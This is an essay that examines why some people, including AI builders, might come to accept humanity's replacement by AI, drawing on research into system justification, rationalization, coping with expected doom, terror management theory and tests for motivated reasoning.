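Chuma Owuamalam, Mark Rubin and Russell Spears think that ordinary interests explain why disadvantaged people support arrangements that seem to harm them, and that no special motive to defend the system is needed. A poor woman may support the present rules because she hopes her group will rise under them. She may speak well of how her country works because she sees herself as part of it and is proud of it. Or she may be accurately describing her society's hierarchy while researchers mistake her description for approval.

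They also find the older theory inconsistent. It attributes disadvantaged people's discomfort to a clash between their group's interests and the system, yet it predicts that they will defend the system most when they care little about their group. Such people should have little discomfort to relieve by defending it.

Jost and other defenders reply that group interest can't explain everything. Some members of low-status groups favour the higher-status group even on tests of quick, automatic associations, where it is hard to see what they gain. In a 2010 study, Laurin, Shepherd and Kay found that people defended their country's arrangements more after reading that leaving the country would become difficult. A defender can add that people who hope to rise under the present rules already trust those rules, and that this trust is part of what needs explaining.

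The election survey is difficult for both sides to explain. Republicans didn't help their party by thinking better of Gore, but those who expected him to be president may have wanted, as patriots, to believe that their country would have a decent one. The phone ban is harder for the critics to explain, because it's unclear why loyalty to America would make people care less about phoning in the car when a ban was certain and more when it was merely likely.

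The critics' account suggests two further reasons why people might accept replacement by AI. Some may hope to do well under AI rule, as shareholders or as uploaded minds. That is still a motive, so a critic of successionism could make the same complaint under either theory. Others may think of AI systems as part of a larger "us", a view that Hans Moravec's phrase "mind children" encourages. Their acceptance should depend on how closely related to the machines they feel, and should change little if replacement came to seem less likely. If people instead accept replacement because it seems inevitable, their acceptance should weaken if it came to seem less likely, even if they feel close to the machines.

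### When there is no afterwards

Kristin Laurin's *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) reports three field studies on whether people rationalize a change more once it has happened. Each compared attitudes just before and just after a change that everybody knew was coming. The first looked at a ban on selling plastic water bottles in San Francisco. People there who answered a survey on the Tuesday after the ban took effect viewed it more favourably than those who had answered on the Tuesday before, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* (2018).

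The second study followed 248 smokers in Ontario, which was about to ban smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. Smokers who were surveyed again after the ban reported doing less of their smoking in those places than they had said at first, while those surveyed again just before the ban gave about the same answers as before. Laurin interprets the drop as smokers playing down how much the law restricted them, although some may have been reluctant to admit to smoking where it was now illegal.

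For the third study, Laurin surveyed 621 Americans twice before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017 and once within three days after it. They viewed his presidency more favourably afterwards, including those who had wanted another candidate and those who thought he had performed badly at the inauguration. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, this happened whether or not they said they had recently learned something that changed their opinion of him. Laurin had registered the plan for this study in advance, so she couldn't have picked the analysis to suit the result. But she couldn't assign the inauguration at random, and other events that week may have affected people's answers.

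The result suggests that certainty alone may not explain why an outcome becomes more attractive. Trump had won the election in November, and by early January probably few people doubted that he would take office. Yet attitudes improved further when he did. Laurin attributes this to how real the presidency had come to feel.

Much larger studies support the difference between before and after. Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025), in *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*, analysed surveys of 49,674 people and ran six preregistered experiments with 4,629 more. The surveys covered real policies such as workplace smoking bans, seat-belt laws and speed limits. In the experiments, half the participants read that a measure was about to take effect and half that it had been in force for a year (Becker, 2025, university press release). People resisted the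 measures more before they took effect.

Granulo and colleagues offer a more charitable explanation than Laurin does. Before a change, people think mostly about their personal losses, and afterwards they pay more attention to what society gains. Telling people about the social benefits beforehand reduced their resistance. This shift doesn't require self-deception, and someone who stops fretting about the inconvenience of a seat belt may be seeing the matter more clearly. Similarly, a person could come to accept replacement by AI because they think less about their own death and more about the happiness of future minds, without needing the belief for comfort.

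Human extinction differs from all these cases because nobody would be left afterwards to find it less bad than they had feared. The improvement that Laurin and Granulo measured once a change had arrived therefore can't happen. People could only come to see extinction more favorably in advance, and the evidence for that kind of shift consists of a few small experiments.

If AI systems took control but left humans alive, people might adapt unsettlingly fast. They could also adapt during the transition. If companies and governments handed over decisions one at a time, each handover would soon seem normal, and people who had opposed it might stop minding before the next one. Results about smoking bans are much more relevant to this kind of AI replacement than to extinction, which would leave no one to adapt.

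It is unclear how far anticipation alone could soften people's view of extinction. Kay and colleagues found that people rationalize large changes but not small ones. If that trend continued, people would be most tempted to rationalize extinction. But the largest change the study tested was a rise in tuition fees. Laurin and colleagues doubt that the trend continues forever, suggesting that some restrictions may be too abhorrent to rationalize even when certain. Their hypothetical example is a government announcing that the state will arrange all marriages.

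Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011) argue in *Preference Change Through Choice* that many real-life preferences are unstable. They jokingly make an exception for the choice between cake and death that the Inquisition offers heretics in a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard, writing that no trick known to social psychology could make people prefer death.

Everyday life partly supports the experiments. Death is certain, nobody can prevent it for good, and it matters enormously to the person who dies, so the experiments imply that people should have come to like it. Some people do find merits in death, such as making room for the young or giving life a shape, and a few of those merits may be rationalizations. But most people would still rather not die soon, and they go to the doctor to delay it.

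## Acceptance as a way of coping with expected doom

Someone who expects AI to take over has to live with that expectation, perhaps for decades. According to the despairing person's hypothesis, approving of the outcome makes this easier. To get from dread to approval, a person has to go through four steps:

1. They come to expect a catastrophe.
2. They decide that nothing they do will prevent it.
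3. They turn from working on the problem to working on their feelings about it.
4. They decide that the outcome would be tolerable, or even good.

The usual description of the third step comes from the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman, who in the 1980s distinguished problem-focused coping, which tries to change a situation, from emotion-focused coping, which tries to change how the situation feels. A student who fears failing an exam can revise, or go for a run to calm down. Emotion-focused coping is often sensible. After the exam, for example, revising is useless but a run may still help.

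Approval is only one way to feel better, though. People can also distract themselves, pray, joke, see their friends or do something useful in another field, all without changing their opinion of the catastrophe. In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, Fiske (1986) describes a friend with cancer who had about a one-in-three chance of dying from it. She thought she could do nothing about her odds, seldom worried and went on with her normal life. She had taken the first three steps but still preferred effective treatment to none.

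The word "acceptance" can hide the difference between the third step and the fourth. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* is by a parent who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, including their infant daughter. It recommends acceptance in the sense some therapists use, letting a painful feeling exist without fighting it. The parent accepts the grief but not the outcome, guesses there may be a 3% or 5% chance of things going well, and thinks a good person keeps trying.

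### What Elon Musk was reconciled to

Musk warned about AI for years before founding his own AI company, xAI (Pastis, 2023, *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’*). In July 2025, while presenting the company's Grok 4 model, he wondered aloud whether AI would be bad or good for humanity and predicted that it would most likely be good. He said he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would be bad, because even then "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen" (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*).

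This is the third step, not the fourth. Musk was talking about his feelings, and he still described the outcome as not good. "At least" usually introduces a consolation. Someone who misses the last train and says that at least it's a nice night for a walk would still rather have caught the train.

Musk doesn't fit the first step well, since he doesn't expect doom. In October 2024 he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10% to 20%, according to Fortune (2024). He was reconciling himself to something he thought unlikely, so despair is a poor explanation of the remark and curiosity would be a better one.

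Musk does claim to have taken the second step. On a podcast in December 2025, he said that he would certainly slow down AI and robotics if he could, but he can't. He also complained that people confuse what he predicts with what he wishes for. He could slow down his own company, which is one of the leading AI developers, though his rivals would presumably carry on. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s ‘AI Nightmares’* (2025) reports that he also said in the interview that he had been having nightmares about AI "many days in a row", so whatever reconciliation he had managed by July was evidently incomplete.

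He hasn't entirely given up on prevention either. In July 2026 he proposed that rival companies review each other's most advanced models before release (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). His ambiguous later post about a "biological bootloader" may come closer to approving of replacement by AI, but it doesn't sound like despair.

### Expecting doom without approving of it

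Eliezer Yudkowsky is much more pessimistic than Musk. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studied how to make powerful AI systems do what people want. In April 2022 he wrote that humanity would not solve that problem and could not survive, and that people should try to help it "die with dignity". He posted this as an April Fools' piece, but a colleague later explained, with his agreement, that only the title and the last answer were jokes.

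Yudkowsky meant something close to the opposite of acceptance, despite how the phrase sounds. He wrote that if he regretted the death of his planet then he regretted it, and that pretending otherwise was beneath him. He defined dignity as the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, where the odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. Every doubling of the odds earns one bit of dignity. Raising the chance of survival from 50% to 67% earns one bit, and so does raising it from 2% to 3.9%, although the first adds nearly nine times as many percentage points. Someone who thinks the cause is almost hopeless can therefore earn as much dignity as someone who thinks survival is as likely as not.

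This is partly emotion-focused coping, since Yudkowsky recommended the idea for its effect on motivation. But he revalued only his own effort, while still considering extinction just as bad. The way to feel better about extinction was to make it slightly less likely. He also said he was taking some time off and trying a little less hard, so despair had reduced how much he did without changing what he wanted.

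*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* objects that the phrase is depressing and would make the post's author work less well. In card games, an out is a card that could still save a losing hand, and a player with only one out plays as if it will come. The post accepts the bleak forecast and argues about which way of thinking keeps people working. Yudkowsky warned against choosing a comforting plan and assuming it will work because everyone is dead otherwise, which would also relieve despair, but by making the forecast less bleak.

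MIRI itself lost faith in its original plan but didn't take the second step, because it thought something else might still work. In a December 2020 strategy update, it admitted that a research push begun in 2017 had largely failed. By April 2024, it was even more pessimistic that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, but relatively more hopeful that governments could agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI (MIRI, 2024). It made public communication and policy change its top priority.

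In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025), Yudkowsky explains how he stays sane. He thinks the character who is driven mad by the apocalypse is a cliché, he avoids making the end of the world a story about himself, and he decided not to go mad. He doubts that many readers could copy him. These methods let him cope with an expected catastrophe for decades without changing his opinion of it.

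### Whether certainty is a comfort

One reader of *The Memetics of AI Successionism* wondered whether a very high estimate of doom might itself be the comfortable belief. Further bad news hurts less when things already look terrible, and it is a relief not to think that one's own shortcomings could decide the fate of the universe.

The first point is easy to put in numbers. Suppose some news halves the odds of survival. A person who thought the chance was 50% now thinks it is 33%, a loss of 17 percentage points, while a person who thought it was 2% loses only one. (On Yudkowsky's scale they both lose one bit, so his version of dignity takes this comfort away.)

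In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, a parent admits to feeling the same temptation and adds that uncertainty is itself hard to bear. The guide also points out that depression makes every forecast gloomier. A person's mood may therefore come before the expectation of doom, not after it as the despairing person's hypothesis assumes.

These two people were describing themselves, and both were trying to resist the temptation, so we can't tell from their observations how many others give in to it. But someone who has stopped hoping can't be disappointed by the next piece of news. If being certain of doom is already a relief in this way, they have less need to persuade themselves that the machines deserve to win.

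### How people deal with death

Another reader of Kulveit's post compared AI takeover with death and listed three ways people deal with a death they can't avoid: they accept it as inevitable and decide that fighting it is pointless, they avoid thinking about it, or they reframe it as something good, for example by saying that death gives life meaning. To illustrate the third, the reader borrowed Yudkowsky's comparison with people who are hit on the head with a baseball bat every week and start saying it builds character. The reader regarded all three responses as distortions and recommended treating the bad outcome as likely but not guaranteed, then asking what would improve the odds.

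A third reader disagreed, arguing that to accept death is to see reality accurately, because death is almost certainly coming. This reader didn't find acceptance especially comforting. They also thought it reasonable to distract oneself from death, because there are better things to do while alive. In their view, a forced belief in an afterlife, or confidence that medicine will soon cure ageing, would distort reality far more.

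The objection seems right about death. Whether it also applies to AI depends on the forecast of a takeover, which, unlike the expectation of death, isn't based on past cases. Even if a takeover is inevitable, resisting it isn't necessarily pointless, because it may be possible to delay it. Someone who is sure that AI will eventually take over could still think it worth fighting for another 20 years of human control.

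The objection also defends only the first two responses, which leave a person's opinion of death unchanged. Calling death good needs separate reasons. Nobody who has been spared the weekly blow from the baseball bat seeks one out to improve their character, which suggests that the victims praise it because they have no choice. Successionists could reply that they aren't in the victims' position, because they would choose AI replacement even if humanity could avoid it. If that is true, the comparison with death doesn't apply to them.

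### Fatalism about nuclear war

For decades, psychologists studied people who lived with the possibility that nuclear war would end the world. Fiske reviewed more than 50 studies dating from 1945 onwards, most of them surveys of American adults. On average, people in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three, and people in Chicago at one in two. By the early 1980s, about 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving such a war as poor. Yet Americans seldom worried about nuclear war, and most didn't write to their representatives, sign petitions or give money to campaigns.

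Their inaction did not mean approval, since 77% supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons. Fiske found no evidence that people expected their own actions to make a difference, which fits the second step. But she also noted that most people do little about politics beyond voting, if that, so many may have been inactive for reasons unrelated to despair.

Fiske describes preliminary survey work by Hamilton and colleagues that comes closer to the psychology of fatalism. Hamilton and colleagues identified several attitudes to the nuclear threat. "Altruistic fatalists" thought war was quite possible and nobody could prevent it, so they should work for the good of humanity in the meantime. They reported little anxiety. "Hedonists" thought war was likely, took this as a reason to enjoy themselves now, and reported moderate anxiety. "Disarmists" worried most.

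People who believed that nobody could prevent a war therefore tended to feel calmer about it, as the third step would suggest. Calm people may also find fatalism easier to live with, and a survey taken at one time can't show which came first. Either way, Hamilton's fatalists responded to expected doom by doing good and the hedonists by having fun. Neither attitude included the belief that a nuclear war would be good.

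Beardslee's 1986 review, *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War*, links the nuclear threat to feelings of powerlessness and deep fear about the future among young people. Feeling powerless evidently did not bring them peace of mind.

*The possibility of nuclear war*, a study from a school of professional psychology in Berkeley, measured something that sounds like the fourth step. People who were more distressed about the threat used more "positive reappraisal" and more avoidance. Distress may drive people to look for a bright side, but in the standard coping questionnaire, positive reappraisal covers things such as growing as a person or rediscovering what matters in life, which people can do while still dreading the war. The people who used it more weren't calmer, so either the most distressed were the most likely to try it or it didn't help them much.

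### When people embraced the bomb

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed survivors of Hiroshima, thought that some people had gone well beyond resignation to an attitude he called nuclearism. In an interview in The MIT Press Reader's *War Begets War* (2025), he defined it as embracing nuclear weapons to solve human problems. Olanoff reports in *Lifton condemns nuclear weapons; gives theory of atrocity* that Lifton had earlier called it "the worship of these weapons" in a talk at Amherst College.

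Nuclearism shows that people can become attached to a technology that threatens them. But many who embraced the bomb did so because they believed it would prevent a war, which is different from thinking a war would be fine. The closest parallel in AI is someone who trusts AI to solve humanity's problems and expects humanity to survive.

Lifton (1987), in *Images of Nuclear War and Human Destruction*, also describes people who found the catastrophe itself attractive. Some religious fundamentalists saw nuclear war as God's plan being carried out. Others imagined a new Adam and Eve who would repopulate the earth and improve on the people before them. Lifton considered these fantasies dangerous but placed the groups that held them on the fringe of society.

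Even these people changed what they thought would happen rather than learning to value an empty planet. They imagined survivors and a better world, where Lifton expected neither. That resembles the successionist who feels sure that AI systems will be happy and wise. But Lifton relies on texts and his own interpretation, gives no figures, and doesn't show that these believers were terrified first and approving later. Belief in an apocalypse that cleanses the world is thousands of years older than the bomb, and some of these believers may simply have fitted nuclear weapons into it.

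Lifton also describes an official attempt to make the prospect more bearable. In 1956 a panel advising the American government worried that people who were too aware of annihilation would want to avoid nuclear war at any cost. It proposed discussion groups across the country to prepare citizens "to make the very best of the very worst". Officials showed little enthusiasm for the plan and did not carry it out, so we don't know whether it would have persuaded anyone.

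### Climate fatalism and action

Later in life, Lifton turned to climate change. According to Truthdig, he argued in *The Climate Swerve* that awareness of the danger could channel an "anxiety of responsibility" into constructive action. Surveys suggest that whether awareness leads to action depends on what people are pessimistic about.

In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues published a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. More than half agreed that humanity is doomed, and 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change. So much worry would be surprising if believing in doom usually brought peace. But "doomed" is a loose word, and some who agreed may have meant only that things look bad.

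Jennifer Marlon and colleagues separated two kinds of pessimism in American surveys published in 2019. People who doubted that humanity would do enough were more willing than others to support climate policies and take political action, while people who thought climate change was beyond human control were less willing. The surveys can't show whether fatalism made people passive or passive people used it as an excuse. They also didn't measure whether anyone had come to think a ruined climate acceptable.

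There seems to be no comparable study of AI. Researchers who asked only about anxiety could mistake a calm fatalist for a successionist, so a survey would also need to cover how powerless people feel and how bad they think a takeover would be.

### Machines as descendants

People facing their own deaths can take comfort in the thought that something they care about will continue, but the prospect of extinction takes that comfort away. A dying novelist, for example, may take comfort in being read by later generations, but not if she expects humanity to die out. In a 1979 book, Lifton described several ways people feel connected to a life beyond their own, which Kirkus Reviews lists as family, religion, creative works, nature and transcendent experience. Nuclear weapons threatened these connections because they could kill everyone at once.

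A reader of Yudkowsky's essay raised the same difficulty about AI. People whose sense of meaning depends on leaving a mark on the world won't know how to live if they expect nothing to be left. Intelligent machines could partly replace that source of meaning, because they might remember us and carry on what we began. Psychologists call living on through something else "symbolic immortality." *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) discusses the literal kind, in which technology frees a person's own mind from a mortal body.

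Hans Moravec comes close to saying that the idea of machines as our descendants comforts him. In a passage Kulveit quotes, he writes that he is "not as alarmed as many" because he considers future machines our progeny, built in our likeness. But the passage doesn't suggest that he was ever very alarmed, and he may have found the idea attractive from the start. Richard Sutton also compares AI systems to children, whom parents guide but do not control.

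Terror management theory would explain why such an idea appeals to people. Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed it in the 1980s from the work of the anthropologist Ernest Becker. They proposed that knowing we will die could fill us with terror, and that we control this terror by believing in a culture that will outlast us and by earning a place in it. If so, reminding people of death should make them defend their culture more strongly.

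In a 1994 experiment, Greenberg and colleagues had some American students write about their own deaths and others write about watching television. All the students then read an essay praising the United States and another criticizing it. Those who had written about death more strongly preferred the author who praised their country. In 2010, Brian Burke and colleagues combined 277 experiments on reminders of death and found an average correlation of 0.35, which is large for social psychology.

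The Many Labs 4 project then repeated the 1994 test at 17 laboratories with 1,550 participants and found no reliable effect. It made no difference whether laboratories followed advice from the original researchers or designed the study without it. Pyszczynski and other defenders replied that the project had included laboratories with fewer participants than its own plan required, and that the effect appeared in the expert-advised laboratories once the small ones were left out. Julia Haaf and colleagues reanalysed the data under many rules for whom to include, and most of their analyses favoured no effect.

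People write memoirs and put their names on buildings, so they plainly want to leave something behind, whatever the result of the one experiment Many Labs 4 tested. But the failure to replicate that experiment takes away much of the experimental support for the idea that fear of death pushes people towards a belief like successionism.

Even if terror management theory is correct, it may not predict more acceptance of AI replacement. According to the theory, people who fear death hold on to the culture they already have, and for most people that culture is made up of other humans. Reminders of death should therefore make most people more hostile to machine successors, and only those who already see AI systems as descendants should become fonder of them. The theory would explain why some successionists hold their view so firmly, but not why a frightened person would adopt it.

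Human descendants, if there are any, also offer a better symbolic immortality than machines do. A person who accepts AI replacement for the sake of a legacy would therefore probably turn to machines only after losing hope for humans. One reader of *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, who doesn't work in AI, argued along these lines. The reader expects people to keep finding new ways to destroy themselves, with or without AI, and thinks a powerful AI would be much better at protecting itself than we are. The reader therefore sees the decision whether to develop it as a choice between a future in which at least AI survives and one with no intelligence left in the solar system.

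This reader does expect doom, but expects humanity to bring it on itself, and argues from there to favouring AI. The argument assumes that humans would almost certainly destroy themselves without AI, which is doubtful and would be a convenient belief for anyone who already liked the machines. The reader still counts human survival as a bonus, if the AI is kind enough to preserve us.

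## Why motivated and unmotivated belief are hard to tell apart

A belief is motivated to the extent that the person would not hold it, or would hold it less firmly, without a personal stake in it. Someone who would rather AI survived than nothing at all may have reasoned their way to that view, or may have needed something to hope for. They would write the same comment online either way, and no one can observe what they would have thought without that need.

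Suppose an engineer at an AI company is 80% sure that replacement by AI would be fine. If she would be 75% sure without her job, shares and years of work, her stake adds very little to her confidence. If she would be only 20% sure without them, her stake accounts for most of it. She could sincerely give the same arguments in both cases.

Nobody can find out that other number, because she did take the job. Her opinion before she joined is a poor substitute, since she was younger then, had read less and was thinking about weaker AI systems. Her opinion after she leaves isn't much better, because she will still know what she learned there and may want to justify having worked there. Doctors have the same problem when a patient recovers after taking a pill, since they can't see whether he would have recovered anyway. Comparing groups of patients tells them how often the pill works, but not whether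 it cured him.

To tell whether money swayed an engineer who accepts replacement by AI, we should ask whether she would still accept it if she had heard the same arguments but had no financial stake. Imagining her as a dentist doesn't answer this, because she might then have never accepted replacement simply because she hadn't heard the arguments about machine consciousness. In practice, the stake and the arguments are hard to separate because an engineer often encounters both when she joins a company.

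### How an unbiased person can look biased

A person with no wishes about whether AI systems will be conscious could still welcome a study suggesting that they will be and find fault with one suggesting that they won't. Critics of AI builders often look for this double standard, and a builder who shows it seems to be protecting a favourite conclusion.

Suppose Dana thinks there is a 90% chance that future AI systems will be conscious, and Erik thinks there is a 10% chance. They read a new study that concludes the systems won't be conscious. Before seeing the result, both thought there was a 50% chance that the study was sound and its conclusion correct, and a 50% chance that it was worthless and its conclusion no better than a coin flip.

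Dana thinks a sound study had only a 10% chance of reaching this conclusion, while a worthless one had a 50% chance. The result therefore lowers Dana's probability that the study is sound to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 17%. For Erik, the same calculation gives 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 64%. They disagree about whether the study is good, but both have correctly applied Bayes' theorem, the rule for how far evidence should change a belief. Both also correctly move toward the study's conclusion. Dana's confidence that AI systems will be conscious drops from 90% to 75%, and Erik's drops from 10% to 4%.

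People reason like this all the time. If a bathroom scale tells a grown man that he weighs 20 kilograms, he blames the scale.

Dana's 90% might itself come from wishful thinking. She might have reached it by reading about consciousness for ten years, or because she wanted her work to be creating something wonderful. Her response to the new study can't show which, because the theorem takes her starting belief as given and her response would be the same in either case. The political scientist Andrew Little (2025) treats this problem formally. Little and Nunnari (2025) point out in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* that people who are confident because of a motive respond to new information much as people who are confident because of real evidence do.

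The problem affects much of the research on political bias. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise two standard experiments. In one, researchers describe the same methods to every reader but vary whether the study's conclusion is welcome to the reader's political side. In the other, they attribute the same information to either a friendly or an unfriendly source. Both experiments assign participants at random, which normally lets researchers identify what caused a difference in responses. But Tappin and colleagues argue that changing the conclusion or the source changes other things besides the reader's motivation, so the experimenter can't tell which of them affected the reader's judgment.

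Dana and Erik would show a large "bias" in an experiment of the first kind. So would AI builders and their critics if researchers asked them to rate a safety test after telling them it had gone well or badly. Builders would probably rate the test higher when told it had gone well, and that could simply be because they already expected AI to be safe.

### Messages that carry no information

The economist Michael Thaler got around this problem in *The Fake News Effect* (2020) by giving people messages that an unbiased person should learn nothing from, whatever they believed beforehand.

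One of his questions concerned crime under President Obama. Participants read that the American murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million in 2008 and guessed the rate for 2016. Their guess had to be the median of their beliefs, a number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. Each participant then read a message saying either that the answer was greater than their guess or that it was less. The message came from one of two sources, one always right and the other always wrong, and participants didn't know which. They then estimated how likely it was that the message came from the reliable source.

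Suppose a Republican guesses 60 and would like the true rate to be higher, because that would reflect badly on Obama. She thinks the rate is equally likely to be above or below 60. Imagine 100 messages about her guess, 50 from each source. She should expect 25 of the reliable source's messages to say "greater" and 25 to say "less". The unreliable source reverses every message, so she should expect the same split from it. Half of the messages of each kind would then be reliable, so whichever she gets, she should put the chance that it is reliable at 50%.

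This works because the message is tied to her own guess. If the message had been that the rate was greater than 70, and she thought there was only a 20% chance of that, the reliable source would send it 10 times in 50 and the unreliable source 40 times in 50. She would be right to think there was a 20% chance that the message came from the reliable source, just as Dana was right to doubt the study. When the message concerns her median, her prior beliefs give her no reason to trust one answer over the other, so any preference has to come from something other than those beliefs.

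Thaler ran the test in 2018 on 987 Americans recruited online. Their chance of winning a $10 bonus rose with their accuracy. On political topics, people rated messages that suited their party as 9 percentage points more likely to be reliable than messages that didn't. The gap appeared on eight of the nine topics and was larger among stronger partisans. Ratings of messages on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. People also trusted messages more when they flattered their performance on the quiz. A repeat a year later confirmed the results.

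On the political topics, participants trusted the unreliable source more than the reliable one, by 6 points. Their guesses tended to be wrong in the direction they liked, and the unreliable source always said the answer lay further in that direction.

One objection is that people may have guessed in a hurry. If a little more thought would have moved a Republican's guess from 60 to 65, then 60 wasn't really her median, and she had a fair reason to believe the message "greater". Thaler found that people spent about 15 seconds on a message whether or not they liked it, so they don't seem to have thought harder about the pleasant ones. This makes the objection less likely to be right but doesn't rule it out.

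Researchers could try the same test on AI builders. They could ask what percentage of experts in a survey put the risk of extinction above 10%, then tell each builder that the answer was higher or lower than their guess. If builders trusted "lower" more, that would presumably mean they want the danger to be small. But a cheerful person with no connection to AI might want that too. Thaler's test can detect the wish but can't show where it came from, and the hypothesis about builders is that it comes from their job. To test that, researchers would need to compare builders with similar outsiders, or change people's motives experimentally. Merola writes in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that scholars of political bias now mostly agree that only an experiment that manipulates the motive can succeed.

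### Why the test doesn't work for acceptance

Thaler's method needs a question with a numerical answer that the researcher knows. Acceptance of AI replacement is a value judgment, so it has no such answer. Suppose researchers asked the engineer how bad it would be for AI to replace humanity, from 0 to 100, and she said 30. Even if there are moral facts, the researchers couldn't look them up to decide whether the reliable source should tell her that the answer is greater or less than 30. Her 30 also isn't a median, because she was saying how bad she thinks the outcome would be, not that the true badness is equally likely to be above or below 30.

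Asking her to guess how other people would rate replacement doesn't help. Researchers could check her guess, but she could correctly predict that most people would be horrified and still think them mistaken. Researchers also can't settle the matter by testing the factual beliefs behind her acceptance, because the most important ones concern questions that don't have known answers yet, such as whether AI systems will be conscious or kind.

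Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, used a method that does apply to value judgments. They surveyed 2,000 Americans about subjects such as taxes, policing and climate change. On taxes, participants guessed what share of income tax the richest 1% pay. Some then learned the true share and said whether taxes on the rich should go up. Others were given the same figure as a hypothetical and said what they would think if that were the share. A control group gave its opinion without being given the figure.

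People who only supposed the fact was true changed their opinions a good deal, on average. Those who learned that it was true gave answers statistically indistinguishable from the control group's. Their failure to change was clearest when the fact didn't suit their politics. Lilley and Wheaton conclude that people like to think of themselves as open-minded but resist an unwelcome fact when they learn it.

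Dana's legitimate reason for doubt may also explain part of the gap. Someone who is asked to suppose a figure can't dispute it, but someone who is told that it is true can, and will reasonably dispute it more if it is far from what they expected.

Still, the result should make us cautious about conditional promises, even sincere ones. Participants in this survey presumably meant it when they said a fact would change their minds, but their answers were a poor guide to what they did when they learned the fact. Someone who promises to stop accepting replacement by AI if the machines turn out to feel nothing may be just as sincere and still not do so.

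### Changing the order of the evidence

Little and Nunnari varied when people learned their own interest, as Babcock and colleagues had done with their bargainers. The order in which a rational person receives information shouldn't affect their final opinion. If someone starts with even odds on a claim, and one argument triples the odds while another halves them, they end at 1.5 to 1, or 60%, whichever argument comes first. If people's final opinions do depend on when they learned their interest, that interest has probably affected how they read the information.

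In their experiments, participants said whether they would vote for real American ballot propositions, which is closer to a value judgment than guessing the murder rate is. In the first experiment, people learned which party's members backed a proposition either before or after reading reasons for and against it. An endorsement from their own party strongly influenced them, but no more when they saw it before the reasons than after. People may trust their own party's judgment, which needn't be a bias.

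In the second experiment, participants were randomly assigned to argue for or against a proposition. Even among those who learned their side only after reading the information, people arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than people arguing against. Among those who knew their side before reading, the difference was nearly 12%. The increase is hard to explain as a response to the information, because everyone in the comparison had received the same information by the end.

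Thaler found bias from party loyalty and Little and Nunnari did not, but both results can be right. Thaler's messages contained nothing to learn from, so no evidence counteracted people's wishes, while real arguments about a ballot proposition may be informative enough to outweigh a slight preference. If so, wishes affect beliefs most when there is little evidence, and there is very little evidence about what AI successors would be like.

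The contrast between the two experiments also suggests that having to defend the AI industry may distort a person's reading of the evidence more than feeling that one belongs to the industry. A researcher who often has to justify the work to relatives might be more affected than a better-paid colleague whose relatives never ask. Nobody has tested this on AI builders, and arguing about a ballot proposition for a few minutes is very different from defending one's work over a career.

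### If 15% of builders accept and 5% of outsiders do

None of these methods can show what an engineer would have thought without her job. Comparing groups can give a rough idea of how much acceptance the job could explain. The figures below are invented for illustration, although 15% happens to match Critch's combined guess about AI professionals.

Suppose 15% of builders accept AI replacement, compared with 5% of outsiders who are similar in age and education and know the arguments equally well. Among 1,000 builders, 150 accept it, but only 50 would at the outsiders' rate. So at most two thirds of the builders' acceptance (100 of 150) is linked to being a builder.

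"Linked" is much weaker than "caused", because a selection effect could account for much of the difference. Suppose researchers had questioned the same 1,000 people before they applied for their first job in AI, and found that 110 already accepted replacement. Then only 40 of the 150 (27%) came to accept it afterwards, and the selection effect explains the other 60 of the 100 extra cases.

The ceiling of two thirds depends on some assumptions. If AI had mostly attracted people who disliked the idea of replacement, so that only 30 of the 1,000 accepted it at first, the job could have converted 120. If working on AI frightens some people out of accepting replacement, there are more converts than the totals suggest. The calculation also covers only what a builder gains from the job, and leaves out other motives. Some of the 50 whom we would expect to accept replacement anyway could be looking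 for comfort because they expect doom, rather than having reasoned their way to acceptance.

It is also weak evidence about any one builder. With 40 converts among 150 builders, a critic who picked one of the 150 at random and blamed the job for that person's belief would be wrong nearly three times out of four.

### Following people in and out of a lab

To find out how many of the 40 owe their view to the job, researchers would need to know what those people would have thought without it. One way would be to survey everyone who applies for research posts at several AI companies, before they hear the result and again two years later. Applicants who only just get in and those who only just miss out should be similar in ability, interest in AI and probably their opinions about its future.

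Suppose 11% of applicants accept AI replacement when they apply, both among those who later get the job and among those who don't. Two years later, 15% of those who got the job accept it, compared with 13% of those who didn't. Acceptance would have risen by two points without the job, perhaps because the arguments became better known, and the job would have added another two. The 150 builders would then divide as follows.

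| Why they accept AI replacement, in the invented example | Builders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| As many as would accept it among similar outsiders | 50 | 33% |
| Extra people who accepted it before applying | 60 | 40% |
| Came to accept it later, but would have done so anyway | 20 | 13% |
| Came to accept it because of the job | 20 | 13% |

The unlucky applicants are an imperfect comparison, because some may console themselves over the rejection by deciding that AI companies have bad intentions. That would lower their acceptance of replacement by AI and make the job seem to change people's views more than it does. A sudden hiring freeze would allow a better comparison, because a company that withdraws every offer hasn't judged any applicant.

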